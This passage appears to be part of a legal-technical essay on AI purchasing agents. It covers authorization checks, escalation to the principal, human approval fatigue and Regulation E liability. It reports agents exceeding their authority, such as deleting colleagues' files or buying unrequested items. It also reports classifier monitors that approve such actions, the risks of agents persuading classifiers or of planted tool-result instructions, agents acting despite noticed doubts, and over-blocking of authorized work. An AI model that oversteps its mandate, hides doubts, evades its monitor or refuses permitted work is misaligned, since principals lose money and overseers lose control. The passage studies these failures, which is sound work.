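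### Facts the verifier cannot observe

Economists call a fact nonverifiable if proving it in court would cost more than the contract term is worth. The usual example is how hard an employee tried. Scott and Triantis describe how parties get around this with proxies, facts that are easier to prove and roughly track what the parties care about. A contract might require a widget that weighs ten pounds, or one "of merchantable quality" and leave the court to decide whether weight is relevant.

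Two hours between flights is a proxy for enough time to make the connection, and it fails during a customs strike. Scott and Triantis suggest writing precise terms where later events are unlikely to make the proxy less accurate, and otherwise using vague terms, which leave the choice of proxy to a court. By this test, a ban on changing airports belongs in the mandate as a precise term, because the distance between Newark and Kennedy won't change. The time needed for customs is a better candidate for a vague term, but AP2 has no place for one, so the traveler has to rely on agency law or the platform's terms of service to supply it.

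A verifier with a live feed of customs waiting times could do better than a fixed two hours. It still couldn't determine how long the line will be on the day of the flight or what the traveler is privately thinking. But the reasonable-belief test excludes those facts too, so the evidence that should decide the case already existed before the purchase. The incompleteness argument is therefore convincing about lists of constraints, but it doesn't rule out applying the tribunal's test just before payment.

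### Identical acts with different justifications

A language model could attempt this by reading the request, the past bookings and the itinerary, and judging whether this traveler would want this ticket. Most current models would probably object to a one-hour connection at Newark with a bag to recheck. AP2 bars language models from its verifiers, but a platform could place one in front of them and send an order to the booking site only if the model approves. If the model were reliable enough, checking an act and judging it would differ little in practice.

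*Same Action, Different Justification* tests five defenses on irreversible acts such as payments, code deployments and database changes. The test cases come in pairs, grouped into five families. In both cases of a pair, the agent calls the same tool with the same target and parameters, but only one call is justified, meaning that a verified chain of causes connects it to an authenticated user's request. A defense separates the pair if it allows the justified call and stops the other.

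Keyword filters could not separate any of the pairs because the two calls in each pair look the same. A language model judge that saw the user's input and the proposed action separated the pairs in the two families where the user's intent was visible, but not in the other three. In one of those three, the two calls in each pair differed in whether the chain behind the call could be verified, and the judge mostly erred by allowing too much. Three stronger models also failed on this family, which suggests that the judge's input was at fault. Another version of *Same Action, Different Justification* adds that results for ambiguous requests varied from model to model.

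The benchmark's designers also built the defense that performed best, Causal-Chain Authorization. It receives trusted records of where an instruction came from, what scope one agent delegated to another, and whether the audit trail covers every step. It separated all five families, with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. A perfect score on its designers' own benchmark is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere, but the comparison shows how much the extra records matter.

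This defense would probably have stopped the agent that ordered a shirt after the user had told it not to buy, because there was no request for a purchase. The Newark ticket would pass, because the traveler asked for a flight and an unbroken chain leads from that request to the payment. The paper acknowledges that an intact chain doesn't guarantee that what passes along it is sound.

### Error rates of deployed classifiers

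Anthropic has published error rates for a model that does this job in a real product. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, replaces many of the approvals users would otherwise give. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files within the project need no review. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err toward blocking. It reasons at length only about the actions it flagged, and clears some of them. It is also told to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

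According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026. Many acts now go ahead because a model judged that the user wanted them.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something as consent. One user, for example, had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't clearly cover overwriting the code's shared history.

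Obvious dangers are easier to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%) that the company planted in a study. Deleting a production database looks dangerous no matter who asked for it. A tribunal's harder cases involve acts, such as buying a plane ticket, that are harmless in themselves and wrong only for the particular principal.

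Yang and colleagues tested that kind of case and got much worse results. Their agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the products' own checkers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions. The difference between the block rates for authorized and unauthorized actions was not statistically significant in any of the three products.

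In one example, a user asks for the deletion of old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke only rules like this, which appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request in a single statement of scope and submitted the same actions again:

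| Product | Unauthorized actions approved, original request | With scope statement | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents themselves received the statements and started the tasks afresh, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

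The original rates are probably too pessimistic as a guide to what a tribunal would find. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately ambiguous about scope, and its labels come from an answer key, whereas a tribunal would ask what the agent should have inferred. Most people would hesitate to delete a colleague's files without being told to, so a tribunal might well agree with the key in that case. But where nobody could have guessed the rule, the agent had actual authority and the checker was right to approve. The improved rates are probably too optimistic, because real users don't write complete statements of scope.

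### Written policy and required policy

An organization has an option that a single traveler lacks, which is to test an agent and correct it before putting it to work. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, studied this for customer service agents. They distinguish the specified policy, which the documents induce, from the required policy, which the organization actually needs. Each policy maps a state of the world σ and an action *a* to "permit" or "deny". The gap between them is the set of cases in which they disagree:

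Gap = {(σ, *a*) : specified(σ, *a*) ≠ required(σ, *a*)}.

An agent fails at execution when it breaks the written policy. If it follows the written policy but breaks the required one, it is, in their phrase, "compliant but wrong". That phrase also describes the agent that bought the Newark ticket.

Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in an existing benchmark of airline and retail tasks. A policy may give examples that the agent mistakes for a complete list, such as an insurance refund for "health or weather reasons" that should cover other unforeseen events too. It may omit an exception, as when a shop allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, which leaves out customers who need an identical replacement for a broken one. Or it may link things that should be separate, as when an airline rule offered compensation to delayed passengers only if they wanted to change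 or cancel their booking.

In all three examples, following the written policy means refusing something the organization wanted to allow. They are therefore more like the $903 flight than the Newark ticket.

PolicyBank is a memory that the agent consults while it works. After each test task, a second model reads the record of what happened along with a developer's feedback, and adds or revises an entry about when the agent may use a particular tool. Choi and colleagues wrote 30 new tasks that depended on the gaps. On the airline tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without the memory, 74% with it, and 90% when given a correct clarification written by a person. PolicyBank therefore achieved 82% of the improvement that the human clarification did. The agent was less consistent with PolicyBank, with a 48% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts, against 87% with the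 human clarification.

The feedback had to include an explanation. When the developer reported only success or failure, the rate reached just 31%, because a failure report doesn't show which clause was wrong. The agent could also overcorrect. After learning that insurance covered more than illness and weather, it allowed a cancellation that the customer had simply chosen to make, and it needed another correction to learn where coverage ended.

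The required policy in this study came from places where the benchmark's answers contradicted its own policy documents, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge would normally count as errors to fix. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn an unwritten rule from explained corrections, but weaker evidence that it can work out an organization's purpose unaided. Learning this way also depends on somebody who knows the right answer and sees the mistake. An airline can arrange that for common requests before launch, but the Lisbon traveler can't rehearse a trip, and the first person to notice a new kind of gap may be the customer it affects.

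### Which errors better models can remove

Better models should remove many of the errors that occur when the judge has the relevant evidence. Misreading "Clean up the PR" is one such error, although Anthropic says it has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes it without an unacceptable tradeoff.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of error in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They kept each operation fixed, varied only the evidence of permission, and gave that evidence to the judge. For example, a refund might be permitted under a current delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked the delegation. Two of the eight systems they tested judged all 160 cases correctly. On 1,215 harder requests based on published access policies, a small Qwen model was right 69.4% of the time, and a larger one that reasoned before answering was right 99.1%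 of the time.

Some failures have simpler causes. When Jing and colleagues asked the small model for a structured review, it returned no usable decision in at least 117 of the 160 cases, and the system blocked the operation each time. Forcing the output into a fixed format eliminated this problem. Yang and colleagues found that Codex's checker sometimes rated an action's authorization as low but approved it anyway, apparently because the potential damage was limited. This happened in 16 of 30 medium-risk cases even after the request stated the scope. OpenAI could change how the checker combines its authorization and risk ratings without training a better model.

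A stronger model helps much less where the rule is missing. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the original requests to a more capable model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage questions and the product treats a refusal as a block. Wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

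More reasoning doesn't reliably keep agents within their authority either. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as agents doing the work, not as judges reviewing it, on 286 tasks based on documented cases of agents overstepping. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, though the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations.

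Facts and rules also depend on each other. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the same actions, using a common procedure. Given the original requests, the models missed 58% of the unauthorized actions, and 62% when they were also shown what the agent's tools had returned. When the rule was stated, they missed 9% without the tool results and 2% with them. For example, a judge can make little use of an instruction to cancel only one's own jobs if it is shown a job's number but not its owner.

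Designers sometimes withhold such facts deliberately. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier because they may contain planted instructions, and hides the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. A similar judge for flights might see the traveler's messages and a call to buy offer 7731, but not the hour at Newark. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by giving the classifier selected facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. This was the main change after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a round of simulated attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

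### What a model's verdict is worth to a tribunal

If the traveler's platform had run such a judge and it had approved the ticket, the platform would certainly tell the tribunal. The approval would have an advantage over most other evidence because the model gave it before anyone knew whether the traveler would make the connection, so hindsight couldn't have affected it.

Its weight depends on how much more often the judge approves authorized acts than unauthorized ones. Suppose that a third of complaints are justified, as in the invented figures used earlier, so that the odds are 1 to 2. An approval changes the odds as follows:

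new odds = old odds × (share of unauthorized acts approved ÷ share of authorized acts approved).

| Source of the error rates | Unauthorized acts approved | Authorized acts approved | Chance that the complaint is justified after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests of Claude Code | 17% | 99.6% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, original requests | 54% | 63% | 30% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex, original requests | 93% | 90% | 34% |
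| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, scope stated | 8% | 98% | 4% |

An approval can therefore be strong evidence or almost worthless, even when it comes from the same product. In the second and third rows, the chance barely changes from 33%. All these rates come from coding, and a tribunal would want figures for travel. It should also suspect that the judge does worse on disputed acts than on average, since disputed purchases tend to be harder to judge.

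The tribunal would need to know what information the judge was given. If the judge had the full conversation, the past bookings and the itinerary, its approval resembles a second opinion from a colleague who read the same file. Its approval has almost no bearing on whether an hour was enough if it was given only an offer number. A platform that wants the tribunal to give weight to the verdict should keep the judge's exact input as well as its answer.

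The tribunal also cannot settle the matter by running the judge again. AP2's checks give the same result every time, but when Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 unauthorized actions through Claude Code's checker three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A platform could run the judge repeatedly and report how often it approves, which would at least show when a case is close.

A refusal could hurt the platform more than an approval would help it. Suppose the judge blocked the ticket purchase and the agent found a way to buy the ticket anyway. With Anthropic's error rates, the chance that the complaint is justified would rise from 33% to about 99%, because the classifier rarely blocks an ordinary action. With the rates Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code on the original requests, it would rise only to about 39%.

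## Escalating doubtful acts to the principal

A model judge that doubts a purchase can raise an escalation flag instead of blocking it. The flag halts the act and puts it to the principal or another human. Before buying the Newark ticket, the agent could have told the Lisbon traveler that the connection left one hour for customs and that a three-hour connection would cost $30 more, then asked which they preferred. The traveler could have answered in a few seconds.

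A refusal ends the attempt even if the principal wanted the act, and often without telling them why. Under routine confirmation, the principal chooses in advance which kinds of act will need their approval each time, as with the calls in the "confirm" class of Racioppi's proxy. The same prompt appears for sensible and foolish purchases, so it doesn't warn the principal that a particular purchase is doubtful.

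Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes a design that treats allowing, escalating and denying an act as separate outcomes. In one example, an agent may recommend spending while the company has enough cash for six months. Otherwise, it must send the proposal and its reasons to the chief financial officer named in the mandate. Fixed rules run first, and a language model then reviews only what they allowed, which it can escalate or deny. An error by the model can therefore cause a needless question, but it can't let through an act that the rules denied or escalated. Haryanto leaves building and testing the design to future work.

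### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the most explicit account of when an agent should ask. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of acts an agent may perform on its own. The agent asks at the boundary of this envelope and escalates or abstains outside it.

An act belongs in the envelope if it fits the task, rests on current and permitted evidence, follows an approved method and falls within the agent's authority. An agent is seldom certain of all four, so Armesto and Kolb also define the envelope by probability:

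envelope = every act *a* for which Pr(*a* meets all four conditions, given what the agent knows) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

Here *R*(*a*) scores how serious the act is, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. An agent might need 70% confidence to reformat a document and 99% to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the new fare costs at most $200 more. Within those limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a notification. If it hasn't been given the meeting time, or the extra fare is close to the cap, it asks first. International travel, a visa risk or an extra fare above the cap requires approval. If the escalation fails, the agent releases the hold.

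Armesto and Kolb present a framework but ran no experiment, so it is still an open question whether such envelopes work in practice. Their sample rules would have stopped the Newark ticket, but only because the trip was international, and they would also have stopped the three-hour connection.

### When asking is worth the interruption

The framework doesn't say how high α should be, but a comparison of costs gives an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the principal doesn't want the act, *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Acting without asking loses *pL* on average. Asking costs *c* and, if the principal reads the question and answers correctly, avoids the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

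*pL* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a nonrefundable $380 ticket, and there is a 5% chance that the traveler doesn't want it. Asking first would take $2 worth of the traveler's time. Buying without asking has an expected loss of $19, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the same rule in terms of confidence. The agent should escalate when its estimated probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. They prove that no other threshold costs less on average if that estimate is accurate. The threshold is 99.5% for the $380 ticket and would be 50% for a $4 purchase, so the agent should make the $4 purchase unless it thinks the purchase is more likely wrong than right.

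The rule assumes that the principal reads the prompt. If the traveler reads only one prompt in ten, asking saves $1.90 on average, which is less than the $2 it costs. An unread prompt may take less than $2 worth of time, but it also reinforces the traveler's habit of ignoring prompts.

Agents also estimate *p* poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions with recorded human answers, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means the model would escalate most decisions even if it were always right. Model size didn't predict which models were cautious.

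These models are well behind the best current ones, and some of the problem was fixable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer. It then made the better choice by that measure in 87% of cases, up from 65%. A platform that wants its agent to ask sensible questions should probably give it rough values for *L* and *c*.

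*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the interruption cost into the costs of notifying someone, of their time in answering, and of the delay. In its model, several agents share one person who is only sometimes available, and each agent can also look for the answer in old records. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the traveler's past bookings contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% if the first fails, and the third 14% if both fail, so at some point asking becomes the better option. The agent can keep searching while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

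Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on more than how uncertain it is. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, since it loses little time waiting for the person's answer.

### Triggers for a flag

Few systems calculate *pL* for each act, and most use simpler triggers that stand in for a high *p* or a high *L*. *The Missing Layer* (2026) gives a sample travel-booking policy that requires the user to confirm any charge above a set amount. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that also check whether the act is reversible. Goodwin advises platforms to pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. Armesto and Kolb's agent asks when a required field is empty. An agent can also ask when its own confidence, or a second model's, is low. The table applies these triggers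 to the Newark ticket.

| Trigger | Would it have flagged the Newark ticket? | What else would it flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | Yes, if the threshold were below $840 | Many other transatlantic fares |
| Hard to undo | Yes, if the fare was nonrefundable | Most of the cheapest fares |
| New or unusual | Only if the software compared the connection with the traveler's past trips | The first purchase from any seller |
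| Empty field | Only if the form had a field for minimum connection time | Trips where the traveler has no preference |
| The agent's own uncertainty | Only if the agent noticed the problem | Varies by model |

The amount and the fare conditions would have been the most reliable triggers, but they wouldn't have identified the problem. A traveler asked "Buy this $840 ticket to Denver, arriving Friday evening?" will probably say yes, because the price and arrival time match their request. The agent's uncertainty is a less reliable trigger, but it can lead the agent to ask about the connection. A platform could combine the two by using the amount to decide whether to stop and ask, then having a model look for the feature of the ticket the traveler is most likely to object to.

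An empty field has an advantage over the two-hour default discussed earlier, because somebody only has to realize that connection time matters. Each traveler can then supply the number.

### How people answer prompts

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic's study using planted dangerous commands is more informative. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one such command in place of an ordinary prompt partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

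The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Even so, a rate this low suggests that many people stop reading the prompts. People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer questions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

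Some users turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

Programmers see far more approval prompts than a traveler would. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. People who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. About a third approved $12 travel insurance, a similar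 share approved a $25 lounge pass, and 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. It escalated all seven actions that went too far and, unnecessarily, three of the other 11. Participants still approved the seven 46.1% of the time. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten apparently didn't make people stricter.

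A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison with the other groups is less reliable because Yan recruited part of this group separately and participants saw only the actions that their own rules sent them.

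Yan's approval rates aren't error rates, because someone who reads that the assistant wants to buy insurance for $12 and agrees has authorized the purchase, even though the task didn't mention insurance. Some participants probably wanted the insurance, or would have minded more if the money had been real.

Better approval prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent builds the attachment from raw invoice rows, though the recipient and file name look harmless. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the actions that broke the user's restriction when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt quoted the restriction and stated what the action would do.

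The fuller prompt raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and approvals of legitimate actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from the facts themselves. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the fuller prompt could be due to chance. Half the actions in the study were violations, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a traveler who sees one bad ticket a year.

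These results can replace the assumption that the traveler reads one prompt in ten. The table shows the $19 expected loss on the $380 ticket multiplied by the share of bad actions that people stopped.

| Source of the rate | Bad actions stopped | Average saving from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompt | 75.8% | $14.41 |
| Yan, every action | 59.7% | $11.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | $8.55 |
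| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | $2.58 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about $0.95 |

If each interruption costs $2, asking is worth it in every row except the last. None of the rates comes from people buying real plane tickets, but they suggest that an occasional, specific question is worth asking and that a fiftieth question in one day may not be. Mittal and colleagues found that users seldom report over-escalation, which also uses up attention they need for later questions.

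### What a confirmation proves later

If the traveler had read about the one-hour connection at Newark and replied that they would run, they would have little to dispute. The agent would have had actual authority even if the traveler then missed the second flight.

A click on a vague prompt is much weaker evidence. Courts commonly hold people to terms they accepted without reading if they had reasonable notice, so a click can still bind the traveler to the purchase. But the click is little evidence that the traveler wanted a one-hour connection the prompt never mentioned.

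The formula used earlier for a model's verdict gives a rough estimate of the difference. If, as before, a third of complaints are justified, an approval lowers the chance that a complaint is justified to about 12% with the error rates for Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompt, and to 23% with those for their conventional one. The chance falls only to 31% if we use the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands and, for safe commands, the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

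Past approvals call for similar caution. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of preference. So even if the traveler had accepted 40 tight connections, a platform could be wrong to argue that they must like them.

A confirmation helps merchants more than it helps the platform. In *Delegating to Machines* (Mathews, Radke and colleagues, 2026), a panel of practicing lawyers describes confirmation steps as "legal evidence" that supports reasonable reliance and apparent authority. A booking site that received the traveler's approval of the exact order could hardly have stronger grounds for believing the traveler wanted it. The platform's position is weaker because it wrote the confirmation prompt and decided what to leave out. The lawyers also warn that too many approval steps lead users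 to approve everything without reading.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed record with two separate flags, one meaning that the agent is acting within its mandate and the other that a human approved the specific action. The Newark ticket would have had only the first. A record with both would prove that the traveler approved the order, but the proposed fields don't include the wording of the question the traveler was asked. A platform that expects disputes should also keep the text it displayed and the time the traveler took to answer.

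Failing to ask can count against the platform. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a comment in the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act. The comment fits an unclear instruction better than an omitted condition, so it applies only loosely to the Newark ticket. A tribunal could still ask whether a careful human agent would have called the traveler first. Most would have, given the $30 difference between the two tickets.

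The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives platforms another reason to ask, because users who were clearly asked before payment can hardly cancel by claiming they had no chance to prevent an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points to another provision, under which one party may be able to reverse a transaction if the other didn't follow an agreed security procedure that would have caught the problem. A platform that promises to ask about certain purchases and then doesn't may therefore be worse off than one that promised nothing. It is uncertain, though, whether a bad choice of flight counts as an "error" at all.

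The platform's own logs may prove that the agent had a doubt. Zhao and colleagues found that many agents mentioned a sign of trouble in their reasoning and acted anyway. If the log for the Newark ticket read "one hour is tight, but the fare is lowest", the traveler's lawyer would need little other evidence.

### Doubts the agent doesn't notice

An agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured information in 300 programming and database tasks, leaving 1,131 gaps. The agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions aimed at a real gap. The four leading models of early 2026 asked about 14% to 61% of the gaps, and 26% to 57% of their questions were relevant. They solved 67% to 91% of the tasks with complete information, but 1% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

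Newer models handle ambiguous requests much better than earlier ones when there is a visible sign of the ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel the flight reservation for "Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name, and repeated the test with 15 other kinds of request. When the search displayed one record and a count of two, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when it listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models opened the second record every time and never acted without knowing which one the user meant.

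When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. More intelligence can't fix this, because an agent that sees the same information whether there is one reservation or two will act equally often in both cases until it asks. A warning that other records might match reduced the newest models' rate to between 3% and 14%, but they then also held back when there was only one record.

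A current model would probably have recognized the problem with the Newark ticket if the booking site's tool had returned both flight times. If the tool returned only an offer number, a price and an arrival time, no model could have recognized the problem, and the remedy is to change the tool. Zhao and colleagues tried this in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and zip code. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A lookup that also checked the customer's street kept the task completion rate close to what it was when only one customer had that name and zip code. A booking site could similarly include the connection time in every offer and mark short connections.

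Simple triggers such as the amount are still useful because they don't depend on the agent noticing anything. They would at least have shown the traveler the itinerary, and the traveler might have seen the problem.

### When nobody answers

The traveler may be asleep when the question arrives. Under the sample policy in *The Missing Layer*, the charge goes ahead only if the user confirms within 60 seconds, so silence counts as a no. That is safer than treating silence as consent, but a missed confirmation can be expensive. The $903 flight in the earlier example had risen to $1,150 by the next morning.

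A fare hold gives the agent more time to get an answer, where the airline or site offers one. A company can name a second person to ask, as in Haryanto's design, but someone traveling alone may have nobody suitable. Zhao and colleagues would also let the agent act and disclose its doubt while the user can still undo the act. A traveler who gets a message about the short connection and has until the next evening to cancel has nearly as much control as one who was asked beforehand. If they read the message and do nothing, they have probably ratified the purchase.

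Agents don't reliably disclose this. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to reverse their actions. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs. A platform would do better to have its software send the message automatically.

Asking is often easiest before the traveler leaves. Under AP2, the traveler is already at a screen approving the mandate, and a quick search at that stage could have found both Newark connections. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for asking early, from a study of 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Asking at chosen points during a task, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

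If the question still comes up too late, the agent can weigh the likely losses, as in the earlier example with Hand's formula. On that basis, an agent that couldn't reach the traveler should have paid the extra $30 for the three-hour connection, since the total was still within the $900 limit.

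## Laws that treat a passed check as final

Suppose nobody asked the traveler about the one-hour connection, and somebody now has to pay for the $840 ticket. Whether the purchase binds the traveler toward the bank and the booking site is a separate question from whether the agent, or the platform that runs it, went beyond what the traveler had asked for. The traveler may have to pay the bank and still have a good claim against the platform. Similarly, Edison's record company had to honor the singers' contracts, but that didn't excuse the agent who had ignored the company's instructions.

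American payment law deals mostly with the traveler and the bank. It often uses a conclusive rule, under which a passed check settles who bears the loss, whatever the principal wanted. Which rule applies depends on how the agent paid. Goodwin explains that Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers consumer credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers business payment orders and all wire transfers.

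### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorized transfers. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a consumer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Benton (2025) adds in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a bank can't raise these limits by contract or because the consumer carelessly wrote the PIN on the card.

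The limits protect only against an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, contains the definition and its official interpretation. Someone other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account, until the consumer notifies the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. If a family member or co-worker exceeds their authority before that notice, "the consumer is fully liable for the transfers", according to the official interpretation.

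Therefore, if a father lends his daughter a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and she spends $600 on concert tickets, he owes the whole $600. He can call the bank to stop further purchases, but that doesn't change what he owes for the tickets. If the same rule applies to the Newark ticket, the traveler owes $840.

The text treats such a transfer more strictly than Goodwin's phrase "presumed authorized" suggests, because no later evidence of what the traveler wanted can change the result. The mandate's constraints don't affect the result either. An AP2 wallet would have refused a $2,000 ticket, but if an agent had bought one with a card the traveler furnished, the traveler would owe the bank $2,000. Under Regulation E, the result depends on whether the consumer handed over the means of payment, which is a much cruder test than AP2's.

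### Whether an AI agent is a "person" with a furnished card

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization. That definition covers a daughter but not an AI agent, though the difference helps the traveler less than it might seem to.

A court could treat the platform as the person, since it is an organization and the traveler gave it a way to pay. The furnished-device exclusion would then apply as it does to the daughter. Goodwin takes roughly this view and considers the bank's position "largely settled", because users who hand credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows unless they had notified the bank or the bank breached its own security procedures.

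Alternatively, a court could treat the agent as the traveler's tool, as the federal appeals court did with Perplexity's shopping assistant under a different statute. The traveler would then have initiated the transfer, and the bank would win again because a transfer by the consumer can't be unauthorized under this definition.

The traveler needs a court to hold that the platform initiated the transfer but never received an access device. Under AP2 this is at least arguable, because the wallet keeps the card and releases a token valid for one order. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, treats whether the consumer has "provided" a device as the core issue. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Mastercard's Agent Tokens, which tie a particular AI agent to a consumer's account and mandates. A token that a payment network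 sets up for one known agent looks less like a card lent to a relative. The argument's weakness is that "other means of access" is broad enough to include a token or perhaps even a signed mandate.

If the argument succeeded, the case would depend on actual authority, which the bank would struggle to prove. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the institution has to prove a transfer was authorized. The bank would therefore have to show that the agent reasonably believed the traveler wanted this ticket, even though the bank never saw the conversation. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may end up paying for agents' mistakes.

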